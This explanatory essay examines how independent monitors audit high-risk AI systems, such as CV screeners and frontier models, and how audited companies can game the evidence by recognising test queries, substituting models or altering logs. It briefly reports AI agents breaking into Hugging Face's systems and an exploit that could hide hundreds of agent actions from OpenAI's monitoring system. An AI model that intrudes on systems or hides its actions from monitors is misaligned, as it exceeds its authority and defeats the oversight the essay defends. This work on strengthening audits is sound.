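# Independent monitors for high-risk AI systems and their protection from the party they audit

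## What a monitor depends on, and who controls it

Monitoring an AI system means gathering evidence about it and judging it on other people's behalf. The monitor may be a person, a firm, a device or another program, and may work once or continuously. An audit is one form of monitoring. Monitoring matters most for high-risk systems, whose errors can seriously harm people's safety or rights. Under Article 6 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems include software that screens job applicants.

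A monitor rarely observes a high-risk AI system directly. The company being audited, which builds or runs the system, usually also owns the servers that hold its records and the interface through which outsiders may test it. The party with the most to lose from a bad verdict therefore supplies most of the evidence the monitor uses. Law, test design, cryptography and special hardware can all reduce the company's control, but each still requires the public to trust someone.

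### One rejection, from event to report

Suppose a CV-screening system handles 100,000 applicants a year. One company builds it and keeps the logs on its own servers, and an employer uses it. EU law calls the builder the provider and the employer the deployer. An applicant for a warehouse supervisor's job uploads a CV, and the system rejects it a few seconds later. A monitor can learn of that rejection only through a chain of steps called the evidence pipeline.

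A monitor depends first on the event it observes, such as the scoring of a CV. A parser extracts fields such as "years of experience" from the CV, and a model scores it at 0.38, below the cut-off of 0.50. The provider controls the parser and the model, while the employer chose the product and typically set the job requirements and the cut-off. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes this split across the hiring industry: vendors design the algorithms but see little of how customers use them, employers configure tools they cannot inspect, and auditors get limited access to the systems and their training data.

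Next, software writes a record with the applicant's number, the time, the model version, the score and the decision. The provider chose these fields in advance, and facts without a field are not recorded. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) describes this problem in an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, whose staff search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings over five years. Nobody had recorded the keywords staff typed in or the candidates the platform left out of its results, and 24% of the records had no entry for gender.

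The record then goes into storage on the provider's servers, where administrators can read, change or delete it. When a monitor asks for the year's rejections, an engineer at the provider writes the query that selects them, and the monitor sees only the results. The Barcelona data included no one aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. They may never have registered, search practices or employers' requirements may have shut them out, or someone may have removed them while cleaning the dataset. Galdón-Clavell could not tell which explanation was right, so the gap could have been a finding about hiring or a flaw in the evidence.

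A monitor may also test a hiring tool by sending invented CVs through an interface. The provider operates that interface, can see which account sent the CVs, and chooses which model processes them. The provider may not have to offer an interface. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of hiring tools but puts no duty on vendors. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that vendors may decline to take part by citing trade secrets.

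Measurement is usually the first step the monitor controls, and it leaves plenty of room for error. Women were 51.5% of the candidates registered in Barcelona and 49.8% of those hired, a difference too small to be statistically significant, so an audit of the totals alone would have passed the system. For vacancies in the middle salary band, however, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786. American practitioners treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact.

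Finally, the monitor writes a report, often under a contract that gives the audited party a say. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies and notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses their non-public information.

In the CV example, the provider controls the record, the storage, the selection and the test interface, and shares control of the event with the employer. An employer that wants to know how its own screening behaves is not much better placed to find out than an outsider. Barcelona Activa could not see TalentClue's matching logic either.

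### Two ways for a monitor to fail

A monitor has a conflict of interest when it has a reason, usually money or continued access, to reach the conclusion that the audited party wants. Even an honest monitor can face the oracle problem, in which it processes its inputs perfectly but is still wrong because whoever supplied them misreported the facts.

A monitor can be free to publish its findings and still depend on the audited party for its data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of screening recommendations at 156 employers, used data from a single vendor, pymetrics, under an agreement that bars the vendor from editing, restricting or vetoing the research. The researchers were therefore free to publish unfavorable results, and they reported evidence of adverse impact by race. Such an agreement protects the researchers' conclusions but gives them no way to check the data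 the vendor supplies.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) score an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's tools share components with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest score becomes the audit's grade, because a cheat needs only one weak point. A regulator's appointee who relies on the audited system's account of itself gets 3 for control but 0 for evidence, so the audit gets 0. The scheme is rough since, as they concede, a 2 on one scale need not equal a 2 on another, but the argument for looking at the weakest point still holds.

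The word "oracle" has two older technical uses. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is correct. To illustrate the difficulty of deciding this, *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses a function that identifies leap years. Given 1900, the function returns "false", and a tester can confirm that this is right because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Most programs have no such rule, and neither does CV screening, where nobody will ever learn whether a rejected applicant would have made a good supervisor. Testers work around this by comparing related runs, for instance by submitting two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and checking that they get the same score.

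The second use comes from blockchains, shared databases that many computers copy and check so that no single owner can rewrite them. A program on a blockchain can hold a payment until goods arrive, but it cannot see the goods, so an outside party must tell it when they have arrived. Mike Hearn, writing about Bitcoin in 2011, called this party an "oracle". Caldarelli (2025) explains in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* that a blockchain can guarantee that data stay intact once they are on it, but not that they were true when they arrived. A broken sensor does as much damage as a person who lies, and according to *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), an introduction from the US standards agency NIST, digital systems in general have this problem.

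This second sense applies to the evidence pipeline. A monitor of the CV system may know what a fair result would look like, use sound statistics and be honest, and still compute selection rates from a log that does not match what happened to the applicants.

### What an audited party can do to evidence

An audited party can seek a better verdict than its system deserves in seven ways, and each calls for a different kind of safeguard.

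| Move | In the CV-screening case | Safeguard aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what the monitor tests | The provider offers the vacancies, or the version of the model, that look best | The monitor draws its own sample, and the provider files its model-building plan in advance |
| Recognise the test | The provider spots the monitor's queries and corrects those answers | The monitor hides its queries among many others |
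| Substitute another model | A fairer model answers the monitor than the one that screens applicants | The provider commits to one model and proves that this model gave the answers |
| Alter a record | An administrator changes a score after a complaint | Outsiders countersign the state of the log, so that later changes show |
| Fabricate a record | The log lists a human review that never took place | Hardware or people outside the provider's control record the event as it happens |
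| Omit a record | The software never logs applicants whom an early filter discards | Someone else keeps a count, for example from applicants' receipts, to compare with the log |
| Withhold a record | The log exists, and the provider refuses to hand it over | The law grants access, and the monitor draws an adverse conclusion from an unjustified refusal |

Choosing may be the hardest of these to catch, because everything the provider says can be true. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that models with equal overall accuracy often disagree about individuals. A company can train many such models, keep the one whose output suits it, and describe the search as routine tuning. Even an auditor with the final model's code and training data would not notice. In the paper's analysis, an auditor catches this only if the company registered its search plan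 beforehand and the auditor can check the model against it.

A cruder method is to edit the parameters of a finished model. In tests on four standard datasets about credit, income and rearrest, this could individually reverse the decision for all but one person in the validation data while keeping the model's error within 1% of the original. An auditor who can only send queries would miss the edit, but one with the code and training data would find it. If the rejected warehouse applicant's case reached a court, the provider could in principle present a similarly accurate model that gives the provider's preferred answer for that one CV.

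A company that can recognise an auditor's test queries can cheat by changing only a few answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how few for an audit that compares the rates at which a system accepts two groups. With 400 test queries, 200 from each group, one changed answer moves a group's rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so two changed answers hide a gap that exceeds the permitted limit by 0.01. To hide the same excess across all 100,000 real applicants, split evenly, the provider would have to change at least 500 decisions. The paper also cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta, which runs a public library where regulators can search its advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and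 deleted what it found. The regulators then found fewer scam ads, and Meta avoided the cost of filtering scams systematically.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Safeguards against substitution and alteration often use three cryptographic tools. One is a hash, a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used formula, produces 64 characters whether the input is one line or an entire model. If the record of the rejection reads "applicant 48213, model 4.1, score 0.38, rejected", its hash might begin 9c41. If the score were changed to 0.48, the new hash would look completely different and could begin e07b. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different record with the same hash.

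A commitment is a published hash. If the provider publishes a record's hash on the day of the decision and hands over the record a year later, the monitor can hash the record again and compare the two. A match establishes that the record existed by that date and has not changed since, which *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) calls existence and integrity. The provider can keep the record private until then. An outsider could still uncover a score by hashing every possible value from 0.00 to 1.00 and seeing which one matches, so a careful provider adds a long random number to the record before hashing it. A published hash of a model file also lets a monitor confirm that it has received the promised file, but not that the provider's servers are running it.

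A hash protects a record from tampering by the provider only if the hash is published. If it stays on the provider's own servers, an administrator can change the record and compute a new hash. Including the previous entry's hash in each new entry makes a partial edit visible, but an owner with full control can rebuild the whole chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* therefore treats a log run within its owner's domain as still requiring trust in the owner.

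A digital signature identifies who vouches for a text. The signer holds a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key's holder signed exactly those words. A provider therefore cannot disown a record it signed unless it claims that someone stole its key. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that AI agents collect signed statements from independent sources before they take consequential actions, but notes that the check confirms only that a source signed a statement, not that the statement is true. Caldarelli makes the same point with university diplomas. A forger cannot produce MIT's signature, but people believe a signed MIT diploma because they trust MIT to tell the truth about its graduates, and a provider under audit does not have that trust.

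If the software logs 0.38 for a CV that the model scored at 0.83, a hash and a signature will preserve the false figure. They also don't show whether anything is missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification company that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses and had to set aside 82 because it might have read only part of them. Of those 82 files, 74 were exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, which is where the company's own instrument stopped reading. The hash of such a file is correct but covers only the beginning of the page.

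### The case for self-assessment

The audited party starts with so much of the evidence that there is a respectable argument for letting it do the checking. EU law takes this route for most hiring systems. The CV provider's engineers, for example, may already know that their parser garbles two-column layouts, which an outsider might take months to discover. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, sets out the argument. Insiders have access to the relevant material, and their evaluations often produce the documents from which an outside auditor starts. Internal evaluation is also currently more mature and robust than independent evaluation, which still lacks agreed standards. Some industry groups told the agency that compulsory publication would make companies examine themselves less thoroughly. Every outsider with deep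 access is also another route by which a model or its training data could leak.

Self-assessment shrinks the oracle problem, because the assessor can look at the real database and ask the person who wrote the query, but it also maximizes the conflict of interest. NTIA concludes that internal evaluation is unlikely to suffice, since companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would, and the effect of internal evaluation depends on how much management cares. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification. They also report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in new AI models that the developers fixed before release.

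Outside scrutiny is expensive, however, and a modest amount of it leaves the oracle problem largely unsolved. Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that the lightest of their four levels of audit would cost a leading AI company $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors at that level largely take the company's statements at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment.

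## Who appoints, pays and can silence the monitor

In most industries, the audited party pays for outside scrutiny. It also chooses the monitor, decides what the monitor may see, and decides afterwards whether to rehire it. Each of these terms rewards leniency, though an honest professional can still work under them.

### What a strict verdict costs the monitor

Suppose the employer in the CV example needs a yearly bias audit. It collects quotes from several firms and is unlikely to choose one that failed a similar product last year. The chosen firm asks the provider for data, and the provider's engineers can take a day or a month to answer. If the firm then reports a selection ratio below 0.80, the employer faces legal trouble and has a reason to hire a different firm the next year.

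In a hypothetical example, an auditor keeps $15,000 a year from a contract after costs and expects four renewals, worth $60,000 in total. If it fails the system, it has an 80% chance of losing the client, so failing the system costs it $48,000 on average. If it passes a system that should fail, there is a 2% chance that anyone will prove it, and exposure would cost $500,000 in fines and lost business. The expected penalty is therefore $10,000, and the false pass leaves the auditor $38,000 better off on average.

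A regulator could reverse this by raising the chance of detection above 9.6% or the penalty above $2.4 million. It could also stop the client from choosing its auditor. A strict verdict would then cost the auditor nothing, and even the $10,000 would deter a false pass. Actual penalties can be small. The policy researcher Keller Scholl notes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000.

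### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from factory pollution in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated the real cost for a textile plant at around 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

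The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and drew 233 at random for a new one, which differed in four ways:

- Each plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
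- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-measured ones earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges re-measured a sample of plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The fabrication was clearest for dust from factory chimneys. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, with 73% between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

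Across all pollutants, the colleges found 55.7% of readings at plants under the old system within the limit, while the auditors had reported a share 28.8 percentage points higher. Under the new system the gap was 5.4 points, or 81% smaller. Auditors still shaded some results under the new system, since they put 39% of dust readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges.

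In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants where the new rules applied, so the result is not explained by better auditors volunteering for the new system. In Gujarat, at least, changing who hired, paid and checked auditors made a large difference, although some psychologists had argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

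Plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audit visits, survey teams took 2,953 samples from 408 plants and found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, gives the reduction as 28%. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from truthful reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including cutting off a plant's electricity, for large violations.

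Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment cannot show what random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues offer evidence from outside the randomised comparison that accuracy pay helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-measurement, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. Without random assignment, auditors could still win clients through a reputation for leniency, and without an adequate fee, an assigned auditor could not afford to take the samples. This argument is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and a reformer who copies only random assignment cannot promise an 81% fall in false reports.

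Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors to plants across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now makes the match, neither auditors nor officials have any say in it, and plants pay a fixed price.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its findings apply to AI. First, auditors booked their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters for the visit, much as a provider can behave well for a test it recognises. Second, the colleges checked the auditors by sampling the smoke and waste water themselves, whereas a second auditor of the CV system would query the same log on the same provider's servers and would confirm a figure even if it were false.

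### Rating agencies before 2008

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to grade each bundle. If an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank could take it to a more lenient agency. The agencies had government certification, but Scholl argues that this did little to restrain them. Any penalty for an inaccurate grade would come years later and was unlikely to threaten the firm, while a strict agency would lose market share immediately.

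Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that found the same pattern in credit ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged loan bundles more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. Their ratings differed most where the company-paid agency plausibly had the most business at stake. Neither study was randomised, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the Gujarat experiment, but they cover a much larger and more sophisticated market.

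The reforms that followed mostly left the payment structure alone. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront, and the Dodd-Frank Act later restricted the other services they could sell to clients, but issuers still chose who rated them. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any sector that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

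### Frontier AI evaluators in autumn 2026

The companies that build the most capable AI models are now working out terms with outside evaluators, and much of the argument has been public. In July 2026 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to admit "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with roughly the access of its own staff. Six companies then signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, without specifying how.

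Fees matter less here than they did in Gujarat. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, investigated the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR takes no payment from AI companies other than access to their models and subsidized computing power. METR disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Other evaluators have more at stake. Accenture, the consulting firm whose AI business was Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, also promotes Anthropic's tools to corporate customers.

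Wanting continued access can therefore bias even an unpaid monitor. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators admit to being careful because they want the companies to let them back in. METR and Redwood were unusually open about this. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the two groups stood by their findings on Hugging Face but said the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

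The company also controls how fast the monitor can work. METR and Redwood planned two days at OpenAI but spent six there over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

#### Who controls publication

Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October, although Amodei had promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. Anthropic kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of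 confidential information, not approval over full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts.

From 21 July to 11 August, a researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page account while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently tell readers where it had done so.

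METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show two further arrangements. Under the first, Anthropic could veto publication of the review or cut any passage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, that Anthropic did neither. They also say that their conclusions did not change during its pre-publication check, although they made minor wording changes and improved a method in response to its comments. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing this criticism to be published, but readers never see the reviews that a company vetoes, so one published critical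 review is weak evidence about the effect of a veto. The review was also light, since the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on 5 November and drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR did so, stating that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk had been redacted, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI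 in 2027*.

Anthropic had announced a looser arrangement on 15 October, before either review appeared. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they assess. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, six METR researchers received company laptops and office space, and Anthropic gave up the right to block their publications. Anthropic may ask for cuts only in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a cut justified. Evaluators with less access get different terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

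#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood.

OpenAI and the employees it fired disagree about the reason for the dismissals. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries NPR's reporting, Korbak says OpenAI gave the reason only orally, citing how Korbak had communicated with METR. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She says she once had access for work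 and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI answered that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it agreed with the researchers on the need to keep models open to monitoring. METR declined to comment. Neither side has published documents that would let an outsider judge which account is right. Even if OpenAI's is entirely right, an employee who reads about the case may hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, and the three say this is already happening among their former colleagues.

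#### What the November agreements settled

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary a good deal. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but may not object to a finding merely because it is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

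Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, and that Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He welcomes the voluntary agreements but concludes that they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

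| Arrangement | What the company may do to the text | What the evaluator may tell readers about cuts |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, test of agent monitoring, July–August | Redact sensitive information from a broad public summary | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| METR's first review of Anthropic's August risk report, 20 October | Veto the review or redact any part | The review states that Anthropic made no cuts |
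| METR's second review, 5 November | Redact any non-public information | That cuts exist, and whether findings depend on them |
| METR inside Anthropic, announced 15 October | Request cuts in narrow categories only | What kind of cut it was, and whether it was justified |
| Apollo inside OpenAI, announced 16 November | Request cuts of confidential information | How cuts affect the conclusions |

The evaluators' position improved over these months, because a reader who knows that a passage is missing can give the conclusion less weight. But none of these published terms provides for an outsider to decide whether a disputed cut was justified.

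### Remedies and the objections to them

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. But someone has to manage the pool, and when only a few companies build frontier models, each large contributor can pressure the manager by threatening to stop paying. A pool also wouldn't remove METR's conflict of interest, because METR already takes no fees. Insurers could pay evaluators instead. An insurer that has to cover the harm an AI system does loses money when an evaluator wrongly passes the system. This depends on whether governments let insurers exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' pending requests to do so. Even then, an insurer would lose money only on harms that lead to claims, which leaves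 out cases like the warehouse applicant who never learns why the system rejected their CV and never sues.

A regulator could assign monitors instead of letting the audited party choose them. Random assignment suits a field with many similar firms, as in the Gujarat experiment, where 42 audit firms were active in the first year. Evaluators of frontier AI are few and specialised, so a random draw might send a biosecurity group to inspect training code. Bias audits of hiring software are closer to the Gujarat case.

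More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in September asking for evaluators to have full editorial control. Companies have some reason to object, because the details that reveal a model's risks are often trade secrets, and a few would help attackers. A columnist in the Financial Express suggests letting an independent security expert decide what to withhold and putting any disagreement on the record. The companies' fear of leaks could also worsen the conflict of interest. Reuters reports that they discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but each embedded evaluator would depend on one client at a time.

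Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing, in either direction. An evaluator who hopes to join a company next year has a reason to please it now. The drawback is that cooling-off periods make auditors harder to recruit. In the same paper, Brundage and colleagues call for the field to grow fast, and AI companies are an obvious place to find people who already know how to inspect a frontier model.

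Legal protection for evaluators usually takes the form of a safe harbour, a rule that shields good-faith research from lawsuits. If the protection is too broad, nobody is accountable for a careless audit, so Brundage and colleagues would limit it to auditors who follow established good practice. Employees also need protection from retaliation, and the OpenAI case shows how hard that is to write into law. The company and the three researchers agree in principle that staff should be free to raise concerns, but they dispute whether the researchers lost their jobs for doing so. A court would need to distinguish talking to an evaluator from leaking, and requiring employers to give written reasons for dismissal would at least give it a stated reason to examine.

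Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Evaluators that follow it answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. NPR describes one such disclosure, by SecureBio, about its tests of OpenAI's Astra model before release. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, but SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment to fit. The disclosure showed readers how limited the test was but did not get SecureBio more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that only a legal mandate would change the balance of power. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, sees a drawback to a mandate, because organisations that undergo an assessment only because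 the law demands it tend to do the minimum.

### The argument over licensed private verifiers

A more ambitious proposal would build a regulated market of monitors. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a version in 2023, and Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, has promoted a similar one. The government sets the outcomes that AI systems must achieve and licenses private organisations to check whether they do. Participation is voluntary, and a developer that gets a certificate from one of these organisations gains partial protection from lawsuits. An organisation whose certificates prove worthless can lose its licence. California enacted standards for such organisations in 2026.

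Supporters want to keep the political question of how much risk to accept apart from the technical question of whether a system meets the standard. Verifiers would compete, which should give them a reason to invent better tests. Brundage and colleagues, who also favour private auditors, doubt that governments alone have the expertise and speed for the job. Hadfield and Clark's version would let the private regulator impose real penalties on a developer. Scholl complains that Fathom's version lacks this power, so a verifier could impose a serious sanction only by giving up its own income.

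Scholl's main objection is that developers would choose verifiers for speed and price, as banks chose rating agencies. A verifier that did more than the legal minimum would lose business. Customers might not punish lax verifiers either, because much of the harm from a failure would fall on other people. Governments have also been reluctant to put large accounting firms out of business, for fear of leaving too few, so the threat to withdraw a verifier's licence may not be credible. Random assignment would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl argues that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests.

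Gujarat's old system was close to what he fears. Licensed private auditors competed for clients under the threat of decertification, and they produced false reports on a large scale. But some of the same firms reported far more honestly under the new system, so private ownership was not the root of the problem. The accuracy bonus also addresses part of his point about competition, because auditors who could not compete for clients still competed to come closest to the re-measured value.

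That kind of bonus only works if somebody can measure the right answer soon afterwards. For a hiring system, a second team with honest data could recompute the selection rates within weeks. No similar measurement exists for checking a certificate that a frontier model will not escape its developer's control, and the first clear evidence that the verifier was wrong might be an escape.

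## What the law requires of assessors and logs

The EU AI Act lets providers of hiring software assess their own systems, so lawmakers largely avoided the problem of choosing an honest assessor. The Act also leaves the logs with whoever controls them, and no article requires that party to keep them in a form it cannot change without detection.

### The CV system's route to market

Annex III, point 4(a), of the Act lists filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as a high-risk use of AI. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn the legal duties into questions for the provider of such a tool. Articles 9 to 15 require the provider to manage risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, log events, inform the employer about the system,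 design for human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. Before selling the system, the provider needs a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets these requirements.

Article 43 assigns the CV system to internal control, the procedure set out in Annex VI. The provider verifies that its own quality management meets the Act, examines its technical documentation, and verifies that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. The engineer who checks a document may be a colleague of the person who wrote it, and nobody outside the provider has to review any of this work.

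Under the alternative in Annex VII, a notified body, which is an outside assessor approved by a national authority, examines the provider's quality management and documentation. It can obtain the training and test data, run its own tests if the provider's are unconvincing, and inspect the trained model once other reasonable means have failed. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems such as face recognition can take this route. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 43*, even their providers may choose internal control if they have fully applied the official technical standards. Providers assess their own software for marking exams, scoring borrowers or helping officials examine asylum claims, as with the CV system.

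Self-assessment assumes that the provider knows its own system, but it may not. Punzi and colleagues examine tools that use another company's language model to read and score CVs. The provider is responsible for compliance but depends on the model's developer for the technical information needed to demonstrate it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the provider and the model's supplier to have a written agreement on information and technical access, and makes breaches subject to fines. The provider still has to take the supplier's information largely on trust, so it faces an oracle problem of its own even before an outside monitor is involved.

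The provider also makes the first decision on whether its product is high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts systems in Annex III that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. A tool that scores applicants cannot use the exemption, because it profiles people. But a vendor might claim it for a CV parser sold separately, even though a parsing error can get an applicant rejected. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form, so providers no longer have to enter a summary of their grounds. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

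### Conditions on notified bodies

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or represent companies that are. They may not do other work that could compromise their judgment, particularly consultancy. A notified body must also have enough in-house expertise to judge the work it subcontracts.

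These conditions address most sources of bias, but not the fee. A provider may normally choose any notified body with the right approval, and it pays the one it chooses, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the notified-body route 3 out of 3 for control of the auditor, which seems generous, since an outside firm paid by the audited party normally gets 2 on their scale.

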